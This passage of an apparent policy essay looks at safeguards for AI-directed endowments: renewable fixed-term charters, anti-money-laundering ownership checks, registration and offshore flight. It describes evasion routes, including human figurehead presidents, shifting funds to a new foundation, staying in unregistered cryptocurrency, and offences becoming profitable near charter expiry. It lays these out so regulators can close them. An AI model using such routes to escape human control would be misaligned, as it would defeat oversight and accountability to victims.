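Early business charters often had a fixed term. The Dutch East India Company, which Brakel calls the first modern example of corporate personhood, received a 21-year charter in 1602 and had to seek renewals. In 1791 Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for 20 years. The bank closed in 1811 after the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate by voting against renewal. The government did not have to prove in court that the bank had done anything wrong.

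A fixed term is attractive for an AI-directed endowment mainly because it shifts the burden of proof. An attorney general who wants to close a perpetual charity usually has to prove serious misconduct, whereas a charity with an expiring charter has to show why it should continue. The endowment would also face a review on a known date, even if its AI never changed and its human controllers appointed their friends as successors.

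Some existing proposals come close to a renewable fixed term. Brensing reports that Leibo and colleagues include temporary entities among the forms AI personhood could take. Crawford would limit how long purpose trusts can last. Neither idea by itself provides a renewal procedure, which an endowment would need if its work were still valuable when the term ended. The time limit in Delaware's draft applies to the test, not to the company.

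The effect of a renewable term depends on how often officials refuse renewal. An endowment with 25-year terms would need seven renewals to last 200 years. If each application had an 80 per cent chance of approval, independent of earlier decisions, about 21 per cent of endowments would last that long. If the chance were 99 per cent, about 93 per cent would, and renewal would be little more than a formality. The workload is manageable. A state with 10,000 endowments would review about 400 a year, which 17 officials could handle if each review took one official two weeks.

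A fixed term can weaken penalties as it nears its end. The company in the earlier example had $5 million and a surplus of $3 million a year, and considered an offence that would gain it $10 million. With a 20 per cent chance of conviction and dissolution, it expected to lose $13 million if it counted the value of all its future surpluses. With one year left and no hope of renewal, it would expect to lose only about $1.6 million, so the offence would be profitable. Renewal should therefore depend on good conduct, so that a company near the end of its term still risks losing future surpluses if it is convicted.

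A founder could also try to escape the deadline by moving the fund to a new foundation just before the old one expired. The law could prevent this by giving the new body the old expiry date if the same AI or the same people controlled it. The law should also settle who receives the fund next. If that were another charity, as it was with the fraternity at St Giles in 1423, the charity would have a strong reason to attend the review and raise objections. Some objections would be self-serving, but officials would at least hear from someone outside the endowment.

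### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and examines how well countries apply them. Under its standards, countries should make sure that authorities can identify the humans who ultimately own or control companies, trusts and similar bodies such as foundations. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that updated standards could cut M-corps off from banks.

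The present rules can fail to reveal that an AI directs a corporate body. A bank taking on a company as a customer looks first for a human with a controlling stake, then for one who controls it in some other way. If it finds neither, it identifies a human in a senior management post. If an endowment's company has a human president who follows the AI's instructions, the bank could record the president's name and learn nothing about the AI. A memberless LLC with no human managers would be easier to detect, because the bank would have nobody to record and should refuse the account.

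*SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in trading by AI agents, notes that identity checks assume a human account holder, and raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls the account. The Task Force could improve these checks by requiring banks to ask who can stop the software, instead of accepting a senior manager's name.

The European Union has gone further than most places in recording owners. According to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a 2015 directive required member states to set up registers covering companies, trusts and foundations. A person counts as an owner if they hold at least 25 per cent of the shares or votes, or control the entity in another way. On 2 December 2026 the EU's anti-money-laundering authority published guidelines on how banks, lawyers and others should monitor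 existing customers. Firms should notice when a customer's owners change (Abbott Pugh, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, 2026). This would help with succession if a new person took control of an endowment, but replacing one AI model with another is not a change of owner.

The Task Force cannot fine a country, so it relies largely on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Being listed makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with a country. *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026) reports that these four countries left the list after strengthening their rules.

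The United States is much harder to influence, because few banks can avoid dealing with it. Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the Treasury has made its exemption for American companies permanent and extended it to American individuals. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), the Task Force rated American ownership transparency "Low" and placed the country under enhanced follow-up. An international rule on AI control would probably have the same weakness unless the United States supported it.

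### Whether strict rules would drive endowments away

Supporters of Delaware's plan warn that a ban would push AI-run business offshore, and some evidence suggests that owners respond to disclosure rules by leaving. Transparency International EU reports that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened a public register of owners, the country for the first time removed more companies from its books than it created. The group treats the closures as a sign of how secretive the country's financial system had been. That may be right, but the figures do not show whether the owners stopped hiding money or moved it elsewhere.

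Some businesses avoid regulation without moving. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026) reports the Task Force's concern that centrally controlled financial platforms stay outside anti-money-laundering rules by calling themselves decentralised. An AI-directed endowment could similarly keep its money in cryptocurrency and never register. There is also a broader case for giving AI a lawful route. Markovic notes that Salib and Goldstein, two of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, have argued that some AI rights could make humans safer.

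An endowment is likely to leave the regulated system if complying would cost it more than leaving. Suppose a $100 million endowment earns 5 per cent a year with access to banks and brokers, and 3 per cent without it. Leaving would cost it $2 million a year, so it would stay even if two human controllers cost $200,000 a year. A $1 million endowment would lose only $20,000 a year by leaving and could not afford the controllers.

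Governments could make registration cheap for everyone and reserve the most expensive controls for large or dangerous bodies. Small endowments could share a professional controller, although this would require an exception to any limit on how many posts one person can hold. An offshore endowment would still need local banks, suppliers and staff for much of its work, and a government could require them to check that it has the same safeguards. An endowment that held only cryptocurrency and did all its work online would be the hardest to regulate.

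| Safeguard | Penalties | Succession | Dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human with real control | Gives prosecutors someone to charge, though it may be a figurehead | Brings in a new controller after each death or resignation | Gives someone the power to propose it |
| Registration with lapsing credentials | Identifies a defendant and can stop payments quickly | Works if the link is to a human, but not if it is to the foundation itself | Cuts off spending at firms that check, but leaves the software running |
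| Human-run body above an AI-run company | Limits the money the AI controls; a guarantee could help victims | Brings in new human supervisors over time | Lets humans suspend the AI and close its company without a court |
| Capital, insurance and developer liability | Pay victims, but may fail after a shared defect | No effect | Falling capital can trigger early intervention |
| Fixed term with renewal | Weakens deterrence near the end unless renewal depends on conduct | Forces a review at a known date | Happens by default unless officials renew the charter |
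| Task Force standards | Help investigators find a human behind an account | Help banks notice new human owners, but not new AI models | Can cut off banking, but do not end the entity |
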